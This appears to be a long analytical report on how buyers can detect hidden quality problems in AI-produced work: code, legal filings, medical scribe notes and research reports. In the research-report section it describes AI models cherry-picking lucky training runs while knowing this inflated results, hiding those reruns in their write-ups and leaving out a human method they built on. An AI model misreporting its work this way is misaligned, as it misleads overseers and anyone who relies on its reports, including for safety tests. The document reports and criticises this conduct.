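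The paper's own randomized trial, which tested the review of default judgment cases, had a better result. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, which is common in debt collection. Someone has to review the creditor's documents without an opponent to point out their faults. People who used a custom AI assistant that highlighted and cited passages were faster and more accurate. The researchers believe theirs may be the first study to find significant and meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy on a legal task.

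Reviewing these papers probably suits AI because the reviewer has the documents and knows what they must contain, whereas someone searching for the best precedent has no list of requirements to check against. The trial also matters because a wrong judgment would harm the debtor, who is absent. Here, switching to AI-assisted work could reduce harm to a third party.

### Research reports graded by hand

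In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks of the kind it does itself, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards that Epoch AI uses for its employees.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A buyer who compared only the index would have thought them about equally good. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so Epoch AI could not have relied on them for grading.

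These are the standards of one organization, and some grades depend on taste. For example, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) criticizes a chart by Fable 5.1 as too cluttered, though another client might have liked the extra detail.

Other errors were objective. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The failures really happened, so checking Astra's figures against its data would not have revealed the mistake. A reader would have had to examine the setup to know that the conclusion was wrong.

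*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes write-ups that were misleading in another way. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each and asked them to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous count, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

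Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their reasoning records show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned those reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own.

Suppose a method is useless but its scores vary by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A report that gives only the best run therefore describes an improvement that does not exist, even though every number in it is correct.

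The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by building on the human method without ever mentioning it. The model had probably memorized that method in training. Owen and Bye say the researchers had to check every result, which removes much of the saving from using AI.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the study came from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project whose members recorded their predictions before the runs. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied each question rejected both resulting papers. A second model, working with different software, failed in the same ways.

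Two papers are a small sample, and the judges may have favored their own approach to the question. The judges had also worked on the problem for longer than most reviewers would, which made them unusually able to spot a weak result. An ordinary reader who saw working code and a finished paper might have accepted both.

### When the report is a safety test

Safety research often involves the same tasks. Someone runs experiments on an AI model and writes a report that a company, a regulator or the public relies on. Readers rarely repeat the experiments, so for them the report is close to a credence good.

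An error like Astra's could make a dangerous model look safer. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 50% of attempts, and a company adds safeguards if the measured rate exceeds 40%. If a low text limit ends 22% of runs at random, the measured rate falls to 39% and the company adds no safeguards. Rerunning experiments could also make a useless safeguard look effective. No customer would complain in either case, because the report would look normal until the model did harm.

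Human evaluators also work under conditions that readers cannot check. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR published it. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual guardrails, and an outside reader would need the same access to repeat the test. METR disclosed these conditions and warned that its measurement of the model's software skills depended heavily on how it detected and treated some of the model's behavior.

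Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Evaluators may therefore want more help from AI just as its mistakes become harder for them to spot.

Buyers of safety research can make some of these errors easier to find by requiring authors to publish every run. A program could then count the reruns, compare the reported score with the average, and list the runs that ended without an answer. Someone would still have to judge whether the experiment tested the right thing.

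### When a cheap check is enough

In all three fields, work can pass a cheap check and fail an expert one.

| Work | Cheap check | What can still be wrong | Expert check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Run it on sample inputs | An unusual input lets an attacker in | Attack the program or analyze it with a solver |
| Legal brief | Look up every citation | A real case does not support the argument | Read the cases |
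| Research report | Compare the figures with the data | The setup was faulty or the author picked the best run | Examine the setup and every run |

AI developers have good reason to train models on quick checks, because they can run these millions of times, while expert grading is slow. Models may therefore improve fastest at whatever those checks measure. If so, buyers who use the same checks will overestimate the quality of the work.

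Design work has the same problem. The Decoder describes a freelance project in which GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, a picture that is supposed to show a 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to notice the fake.

Passing most of an expert's criteria may not be enough either. In a test of long office projects described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. If a report meets 18 of 20 criteria, a client who checks three of them at random has about a 72% chance of finding nothing wrong.

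But AI work sometimes passes the expert check. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI work on real freelance projects with the work of paid professionals. Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on about 16% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clients with projects like those would lose nothing by buying the AI version, but they would need to know in advance which ones they were.

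Quick checks differ least from expert checks when the buyer can see everything that matters, as with a simple chart. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates charting in its daily work.

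## Software projects before and after adopting AI

Expert tests cover single programs, usually written for tasks that researchers chose. Researchers can learn how AI affects software that people maintain for years by following whole projects before and after their developers adopt an AI tool.

Most projects grow, and bigger programs have more faults, so just comparing a project's faults before and after it adopts AI would be misleading. Suppose a scanner reports 200 possible faults in a project when its developers adopt an AI tool and 300 six months later. Over the same months, a similar project that never adopts the tool goes from 200 to 230. The first project would probably have reached about 230 anyway, so the tool's estimated effect is an increase of about 30% (300/230). Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and the comparison project is a matched control.

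The method assumes that both projects would have followed the same path without the tool. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the two followed similar trends in the months before adoption. They have no way to check the developers' plans, so if a team adopts an AI tool because it is about to build a large new feature, they will attribute the feature's code and faults to the tool.

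Open-source projects suit this method because their code and its dated change history are public. Researchers can run the same scanner on the version from any month and often find the day an AI tool's settings file first appeared. Thousands of other projects can serve as controls. Clinics and law firms keep their files confidential, and no scanner can count the symptoms missing from an old medical note. A hospital group that introduced AI scribes one clinic at a time could make a similar comparison privately, but it would need recordings of visits from before it introduced them.

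### Two months of extra speed

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that can change many files at once. They found 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose developers had added Cursor settings files, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these to 1,380 projects that had no such files but had the same main programming language and were similar in age and recent activity.

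Projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, added three to five times as much code as expected in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The number of static-analysis warnings, which a scanner produces by reading code without running it, rose by an average of 30%. Code complexity, a score for how hard code is for a person to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted, and they were larger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor settings made at least 80% of the changes, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

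*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to agents that write and submit whole changes on their own. It separated 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 whose developers had already used an AI editor.

| Projects | Code added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Adopted agents as their first AI tool | +77% | +18% | +35% |
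| Adopted agents after an AI editor | −6% (may be chance) | +19% (may be chance) | +43% |

The researchers' main figures for agents, about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity, are averages of the two groups. Agents sped up development substantially only where they were the first AI tool. Teams already using AI editors may have had most of the gain already, or their larger, more popular projects may have limited how quickly anyone could add code. These teams seem to have got the extra complexity without the extra speed. But their code was already unusually complex two months before they adopted agents, so agents cannot have caused all the extra complexity.

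### How solid the decline is

Much of the rise in warnings seems to come from having more code. When He and colleagues used a model that accounts for each project's growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by 9%. A team that wrote the same amount of code by hand might therefore have had about as many warnings.

He and colleagues also repeated their main analysis with two other statistical methods. One also showed warnings and complexity rising, but by less. The other estimated that warnings fell by 10% and complexity by 4%, though either change could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that this last method was too imprecise to detect a real rise. Imprecision explains only part of the disagreement, because the method's 95% ranges end at about +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, well below the main estimates of 30% and 42%.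 Those exact figures therefore deserve less confidence than the finding that both measures rose.

Many of the warnings are also minor. In a sample that He and colleagues sorted by type, new warnings about naming conventions rose from 12 to 33 per project per month after adoption, security warnings from 1.8 to 3.8, and logic error warnings from 7.6 to 9.7. Warnings about outdated functions became less common. These counts have no control group, so some of the increases would have happened without Cursor.

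The studies compare projects that visibly adopted one kind of AI tool with control projects that may also have used AI, since a developer can paste code from a chatbot without leaving a trace. They could therefore understate the difference between using AI and not using it. The Cursor data end in August 2025 and the agent data in November 2025, so most of the code came from models much weaker than those of late 2026.

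### Measures that mislead

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compares 74 Java projects that had adopted AI agents with 77 controls. It looks for flaws in how the parts of a program depend on one another, such as two parts that each need the other to work, which makes both hard to change. Flaws per thousand lines of code fell by 6.7% because the amount of code grew by 12.8% while the number of flaws barely changed.

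A software vendor could truthfully advertise a decline in flaws per line of code without having fixed any. If a program with 300 flaws grows from 100,000 lines to 113,000 and the new code adds no flaws, its rate falls from 3 per thousand lines to about 2.7.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 608 mostly small projects before and after their first recorded AI chat. The average number of bug fixes per project hardly changed, but their share of all changes rose from 9.6% to 16.9% because developers made fewer changes of other kinds. The higher share could be mistaken for a decline in quality. The study found no broad deterioration in bug reports, testing or the results of automated checks. Reported problems took longer to resolve, 29 days on average compared with 10 before. The study had no control group, so the delay could reflect developers losing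 interest as their projects aged.

### From warnings to repairs

A program can have many warnings without failing. For example, a hotel's booking system can have hundreds of warnings about naming and never lose a reservation. None of these studies observed users, so they cannot show whether programs crashed more often or leaked more data.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, recording when and why each line was changed or deleted. Developers revised agent-written and human-written code at similar overall rates, but they corrected agent-written code at a 46% higher rate, and fixed bugs in particular at a 45% higher rate. Scanners also found that agents' changes introduced more security weaknesses.

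This is better evidence of lower quality than a complexity score, because somebody thought the code was wrong enough to fix. It does not prove that an agent would do worse than a person on the same task, because developers may give agents different work. The researchers also identified agents by the names and signatures in each project's records, so some of the "human" code probably came from AI too.

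In the study, for every additional ten percentage points of changes that a project accepted without review, its agent-written code needed about 6% more upkeep relative to its human-written code. At that rate, a project that skipped review for 60% of changes would have about a third more relative upkeep than one that skipped it for 10%. Projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways, so requiring reviews might reduce upkeep by less than these figures suggest.

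Counting repairs captures only the bugs that developers found. The 46% figure therefore understates the problem if agents' bugs are harder to notice, and overstates it if developers inspect agents' code more closely than their colleagues' code.

### Whether written instructions help

Many teams give their agents a short file of standing instructions, such as a rule to run a style check before declaring a task finished. If these instructions prevented most of the added complexity, they would be a very easy remedy.

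In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided the projects from the agent study by whether they had saved instructions or other AI settings with their code. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively. The projects with the files also added somewhat more code than the others, so their smaller increases did not come with slower output.

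The study's design does not support causal conclusions, and the researchers call their results "hypothesis-generating". They classified each project by the files it had in November 2025, at the end of the study. Among the agent-first projects with instructions, only 3.8% had committed instructions before the month they adopted an agent. The rest wrote them in that month or later, so the instructions could not have shaped all the code that the study credits to them. Teams that write instructions may also review more strictly or pay for better models. A rough calculation from the published standard errors also suggests that a difference as large as 53% versus 27% could arise by chance about one time in five.

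Experiments avoid these problems by giving the same agent the same task with and without instructions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), named after a common type of instruction file, tested four agents this way. The files did not significantly affect whether agents completed their tasks, but they raised the cost. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents and also found no benefit. The agents failed because they could not write the required code, not because they lacked information about the project.

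These results conflict with the repository study less than they seem to, because the experiments measured whether the code worked, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured how complex it was. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, agents given instructions generally followed them and did more testing. A rule against deeply nested code might therefore make a program easier to maintain without making it more likely to work. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning instructions to projects about to adopt an agent, then comparing complexity and repairs a year later.

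An instruction file is weak evidence of careful work for a buyer, because a developer could copy one from another project in a minute. In a separate sample of company projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams never revised 74% of their AI settings and instruction files after first saving them.

### Surveys of unverified code and outages

Repository studies mostly cover open-source software, so evidence about companies comes largely from surveys. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

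Undo, which sells debugging software, paid for a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of them had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents estimated that 35% of AI-written code went into use before their teams fully understood it. An earlier survey by Qodo, which sells tools for checking code, had a similar result, published as *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026).

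The result most relevant to lemons comes from New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools. *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) found that most respondents rated AI code higher than human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents once it was in use. This would fit with AI making code look better without making it more reliable. But New Relic and the other three companies all sell remedies for the problems their surveys describe, so they have an interest in these findings.

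Even an honest survey could not show that AI caused the outages. Suppose AI wrote 30% of a company's code, and this code fails as often as the rest. If the company has five incidents in six months, there is an 83% chance that at least one involves AI code. So Undo's 81% is about what such companies would report even if AI had made nothing worse.

An increase in incidents is also hard to interpret, because incidents can rise with the number of changes even if the quality of the code stays the same. Half of the respondents in the LeadDev survey said each developer now submitted at least 25% more changes than before AI. If each change is as likely to fail as before, 25% more changes will cause about 25% more failures.

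A single outage usually has several causes as well. Imagine that a hotel's booking system fails on a holiday weekend. An AI agent wrote the faulty line, a developer approved it, nobody had tested the system with that many guests, and the backup server had the wrong settings. An engineering leader could truthfully attribute the outage to AI, poor testing or a configuration error. To judge whether AI was to blame, one would have to know whether people writing the same feature would have made the same mistake less often.

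An investigation into why software failed may be unreliable if the team uses AI to conduct it. In Undo's survey, 93% of respondents said that an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the cause of a problem. Some of these investigations will therefore also be wrong about AI's role in the failure.

Companies could produce better evidence from their own records. They would need to label which changes AI wrote, trace every outage to the change that triggered it, even when nobody suspected AI, and compare failure rates for AI and human changes of similar size and purpose.

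### Who sees the decline

Whether this is silent degradation depends on the observer. A project's developers can see much of the decline, because they do the extra repairs and anyone can run the scanner that the researchers used, which has a free version. For them, the problem is closer to a maintenance burden that they chose or failed to anticipate.

A hotel owner who commissions a booking system probably doesn't see this decline, even if it is plain in the project's records. The extra complexity affects the owner only later, perhaps when a developer quotes 3,000 dollars for a change that would have cost 2,000 in a simpler program. Nobody offers a quote for the simpler program, so the owner has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

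The owner may still have made a good purchase. AI can deliver features sooner and for less money, and if agents can also maintain the program cheaply, a score for how hard its code is for people to read matters less. He et al. acknowledge that complexity measures were designed for code that people write. Readability still matters wherever a person has to review the code for safety, because a security flaw is harder to spot in a payment page whose code is hard to read.

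On present evidence, AI adoption has probably made many open-source projects harder to maintain, and agents' code needs more correction than people's. The studies do not establish that software has become more dangerous to its users. They also do not include prices or buyers' own measures of quality, and fully demonstrating silent degradation would require both.

Buyers could make the decline in quality easier to notice at little cost. A contract could require the developer to report the total number of warnings before and after each delivery, the share of changes that a person reviewed, and the number of corrections made in the six months after delivery. The totals matter because a developer can improve any rate per line by delivering more lines.

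## What courts, auditors and patient bodies have recorded

Outsiders usually learn about an error in confidential legal, medical or consulting work only after a court, an auditor or a patient makes it public.

### How many court cases involve invented material

The largest collection of such errors comes from court decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, lists decisions about material that AI made up, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, so an accusation from the other side is not enough. A brief with 23 fake citations counts as one case.

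*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The total in January was 719, according to *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026). Quarterly figures are more informative because a running total can only grow. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

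These figures probably exaggerate the decline, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The database has grown by 1,615 cases since the January count, but the quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. If the quarterly figures are based on the date of the decision, at least 225 of the added cases were decided before 2026. The latest quarters are also likely to gain cases as he finds more decisions from those months.

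The database also depends on which courts publish their decisions. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed came from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor. Charlotin told Robert that he finds American cases more easily than others because courts there make more of their records available.

Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British collection of confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, which reached 100 entries in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), people without a lawyer account for 64% of entries, lawyers and law firms for 18%, and mixed or unclear cases for the rest. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing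 how many filings each group drafts with AI.

Only the lawyers' cases involve a client who paid for careful work and may not have received it. A person who drafts her own brief with a chatbot has not hired a professional who could cut corners, so the total of 2,334 overstates how often courts have caught lawyers giving clients defective work.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the recent decline, and does not consider invented citations a major problem. His view is somewhat more credible because he has developed a citation checker and would benefit if lawyers were more worried. But free models, which people without lawyers are likely to use, may not have improved steadily. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting requests to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked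 more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse than those, with 6.57% of its citations wrong. GPT-5.1 is now outdated, so newer models could still explain the decline.

### A made-up case in a decision to prosecute a child

The English ruling *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, from October 2026, shows how long an invented case can go unnoticed. A boy had asked the High Court to overturn a decision to prosecute him for something he allegedly did when he was 11. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, had made that decision. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes and quotes the judgment.

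The boy's solicitors had asked the CPS in February to review its decision to charge him. On April 21, a senior prosecutor decided to continue and wrote down her reasons. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS did not send the written record to the boy's lawyers until October 7, when the case was about to reach the court.

The lawyers then discovered that one of the authorities in the record, cited three times as *R v J*, did not exist. By October 15 the prosecutor had signed a witness statement saying she had meant a different case, a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal points she had drawn from it were not in that decision either, and were wrong in law.

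The boy's lawyers took about a week to find an error that had been in the CPS's file for more than five months. If he had not gone to court, perhaps nobody outside the CPS would have read the document.

The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", but their answer on whether the false citation affected the outcome was a "firm" no, and they dismissed the boy's challenge. The judgment does not discuss how the false citation arose. The Guardian reported that it came from an AI summary in an internet search, while the CPS confirmed only that the error arose from online legal research. The CPS also said it had a strict AI policy that required human checks for accuracy, yet the false citation still reached the court. Such a policy is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked a particular document.

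Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that this had happened before. According to the AI Incident Database, in June 2025 the CPS opposed the appeals of two people facing extradition in a document that cited two nonexistent authorities. The court had the document when it decided whether to let the appeals proceed, but nobody noticed the false citations, Legal Cheek (2026) reports. They were discovered before the full hearing in February 2026. The CPS said that AI was the likely source, but blamed the lawyer's failure to check. The judge accepted its apology because the false citations had not affected the result.

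### Why courts catch errors that clients miss

Court filings are unusually easy to check. The other side pays a lawyer to look for weaknesses, and the lawyer has the expertise to recognize them. A citation includes the information needed to look up the case. When an error is found, the judge has a reason to write about it in a decision that others can read.

In a New York foreclosure appeal, the bank's lawyer found that the borrower's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. The borrower's lawyer called them citation or formatting errors, then filed papers with more fake citations. The filings eventually contained 23 in total, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

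Even opposing lawyers miss some fake citations. In the year to June 2026, American courts admonished lawyers for failing to report fake citations in the other side's filings, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). A lawyer who hasn't looked up the citations in an opponent's brief can know as little about their accuracy as a client does.

In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A lookup does not reveal these errors, but software can help find them. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked AI models to find them. A GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases and the web did best.

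| Error in the citation | Share the agent found |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the argument | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The score for page numbers is low because free databases often lack the official ones. The high scores for the other errors suggest that courts could soon catch most of them cheaply, provided the software does not also flag too many correct citations. But none of the five categories covers a precedent that the brief should have cited and did not.

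Most legal work never faces an opponent like this. A lawyer might tell the hotel owner in a letter that a cancellation policy is lawful, citing an invented case. The owner has no reason to look it up, and probably follows the advice for years without a dispute. The other party to a contract does read it, but a badly drafted clause has no false citation to check, and its faults may matter only if the deal goes wrong. The number of court cases is therefore a poor guide to how often contracts and letters of advice contain errors.

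### What sanctions cost and whether they work

Judges have mostly imposed small fines on lawyers for AI errors in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In a case described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course about AI, but still granted part of his motion. In a bankruptcy dispute before the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, one judge found "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and wanted sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

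Lawyers who cite nonexistent cases can face more than a fine. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" afterwards, though some still win because they are right on the merits. English judges can also refer a lawyer to the police or punish contempt of court. The opponent and the court lose time on the nonexistent cases, as a New York judge complained in January 2026. This is a third-party harm, because they did not choose the lawyer or the software.

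Even small fines could deter lawyers from citing cases without checking that they exist. Suppose a lawyer charges a flat fee, values her time at $300 an hour and files a brief with 30 citations. Checking that the cases exist takes a minute each, or $150 of her time. A $5,000 fine makes this worthwhile if at least 3% of lawyers who skip it are fined. Reading all 30 cases takes ten hours, worth $3,000, so the same fine makes that worthwhile only if at least 60% of those who skip it are fined. Fines of this size may therefore lead lawyers to remove invented cases from their briefs but leave misdescribed ones in.

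It is unclear whether sanctions have slowed the filings. The number of filings grew between 2023 and early 2026 despite sanctions, and in February 2025 a federal court in Indiana considered "lesser sanctions" insufficient. But many more lawyers also began using AI, so the number of cases could rise even if each lawyer became more careful. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students and recent graduates working at firms for the summer of 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

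The decline in 2026 could be due to sanctions, better models or both. Professional discipline threatens lawyers but not people who represent themselves, so if it caused the decline, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than those involving self-represented litigants. Researchers could check this with Charlotin's downloadable data, which includes the type of party. They would also have to allow for lawyers having better tools.

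### Ontario's purchase of AI scribes

The Ontario government tested AI scribes before approving them, an advantage that most buyers of AI work lack. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals judged the notes that the bidders' scribes produced. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the professionals' comments in a special report of May 12, 2026, and found that all 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with errors.

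Nine of the 20 AI scribes produced notes with invented details. Some added a blood test or a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned, and one note included "no masses found" although the recording contained nothing about masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

The auditors found that 17 scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. The chart that summarizes the errors shows only the six, so a reader who relied on it would think that 30% of the scribes had this problem instead of 85%.

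Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these products make mistakes in practice. No doctor wrote notes from the same recordings for comparison, and the products have probably changed since the approved list took effect in April 2025. But the evaluators had direct evidence about quality, and the scoring system gave it very little weight.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score of approved vendors |
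|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note templates and languages | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

The remaining points were for privacy and security. Vendors needed 371 of the 530 points to be approved. The average approved vendor scored 405 and would have passed even with a zero for accuracy. A vendor with no presence in Ontario could score at most 371, so it needed full marks on everything else, including accuracy.

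A government may have good reasons to favor local firms, such as jobs or easier support. Keeping patients' data in Canada had its own criterion, so it was not a reason for these 159 points. Under this system, vendors could gain more by accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes, which was worth up to 53 points, than by going from average to perfect accuracy, which was worth 8.

Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight, arguing that the combined weight of the mandatory and scored requirements was appropriate. The mandatory requirements came at an earlier stage and included producing comprehensive notes, but vendors only had to declare that they met them. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases, but cited security and privacy as the reason, not accuracy. It also agreed to ask vendors whether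 future scribes could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed each note.

The auditors do not report that any patient came to harm. They examined the purchase and did not compare patients' records with what happened at appointments, so they were unlikely to find such a case. Doctors may also have corrected many of the errors before signing the records.

Unlike Akerlof's buyers, Supply Ontario had seen evidence of quality, but it still approved all 20 vendors. Doctors who bought from the list could tell only that a product had passed, which did not depend on its accuracy, so they had much the same problem as if nobody had tested it. Publishing each vendor's accuracy score would have cost almost nothing.

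### Regulation and patients' reports in England

The auditors contrast Ontario with England, where the National Health Service (NHS) issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. The guidance directs hospitals and clinicians to use only products registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy.

Registration gives the regulator a list of products and a company to hold responsible for each. Class I is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers normally declare their own Class I devices compliant, so registration does not mean that anyone has independently tested a product's accuracy. An English clinic that checks only for registration therefore relies on the vendor's word, as Supply Ontario did at its first stage.

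Patients who read their records can also report errors, for example to Healthwatch England, the national body that gathers people's experiences of health and social care. But a patient is more likely to object to a record of an illness she never had than to the omission of something she said. If she notices that her breathlessness is not in the note, she may assume the doctor didn't think it important. Patient complaints will therefore underrepresent omissions.

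### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

No opposing lawyer or patient checks a consulting report, but an expert may still read it if it is published. In 2025, the Australian government published a report on the computer system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government had commissioned the report from Deloitte Australia for about 440,000 Australian dollars.

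Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed a book to a law professor whose work he knew. He had never heard of the book, which was outside her field and turned out not to exist. The report also cited other nonexistent works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model, and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The government said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, because an analysis can be right even if its references are wrong. But invented references are evidence that nobody checked them, and readers cannot tell from the corrected footnotes how carefully anyone checked the rest of the report.

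The department had paid for the report, accepted it and published it without noticing the errors. An unpaid outsider who happened to know the supposed author's work found them. Companies usually keep their consultants' reports private, so a similar report for a hotel chain would probably never reach such a reader, and the chain would have no reason to ask for a refund.

### Why these records cannot give an error rate

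An error enters the public record only if someone recognizes it and makes it public. Suppose lawyers use AI to write 10,000 court briefs and 10,000 letters of advice, and 2% of each, or 200, contain an invented case. If opponents notice half of the bad briefs and half of those lead to a published decision, 50 enter the record. If clients notice four of the bad letters and complain privately, no letters enter the record. Someone who relied on the public record would conclude that AI is dangerous in court and safe for advice, even though the error rates are the same.

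Trends can mislead in the same way. If AI tools invent half as many cases but opponents become twice as good at finding them, the number on record stays at 50 while the true number falls by half. If the tools start misdescribing real cases instead of inventing them, the number on record falls but clients are no better off. Charlotin's falling quarterly figures could reflect fewer errors or less visible ones.

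Known cases are a tiny fraction of the millions that courts handle, as Social Science Space notes. That count leaves out errors nobody noticed, so it doesn't show that errors are rare. Lee told the Guardian that the known British cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", since many lower courts never publish their decisions. Nobody can tell from the records how many other cases there are.

For court filings, at least, researchers could estimate how many contain invented cases by drawing 1,000 briefs at random from public court files and having software look up every citation. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case, they would expect to find about ten. A person would have to check each citation the software could not find, because free databases are incomplete. The sample should also include briefs from before ChatGPT, because people make citation mistakes too. Liu and colleagues' agent found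 more than ten previously unnoticed human mistakes in such briefs.

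## Evidence from prices, hiring and insurance

Court and audit records contain only the errors that somebody made public. Prices might reveal more, because buyers who suspect that quality has fallen will pay less or look for safer sellers. If careful work is being driven out because buyers cannot judge quality, four things should change, though each could also change for other reasons.

| Expected change | Why hidden quality would cause it | What else could cause it |
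|---|---|---|
| Prices fall for all sellers | Buyers pay only for average quality | AI makes the work cheaper to produce |
| Careful sellers leave | The price no longer covers their costs | Clients use AI to do the work themselves |
| Signals of quality stop working | Poor sellers can send them too | Sellers now differ less in quality |
| Guarantees spread | Careful sellers use them to stand out | Large clients start to require them |

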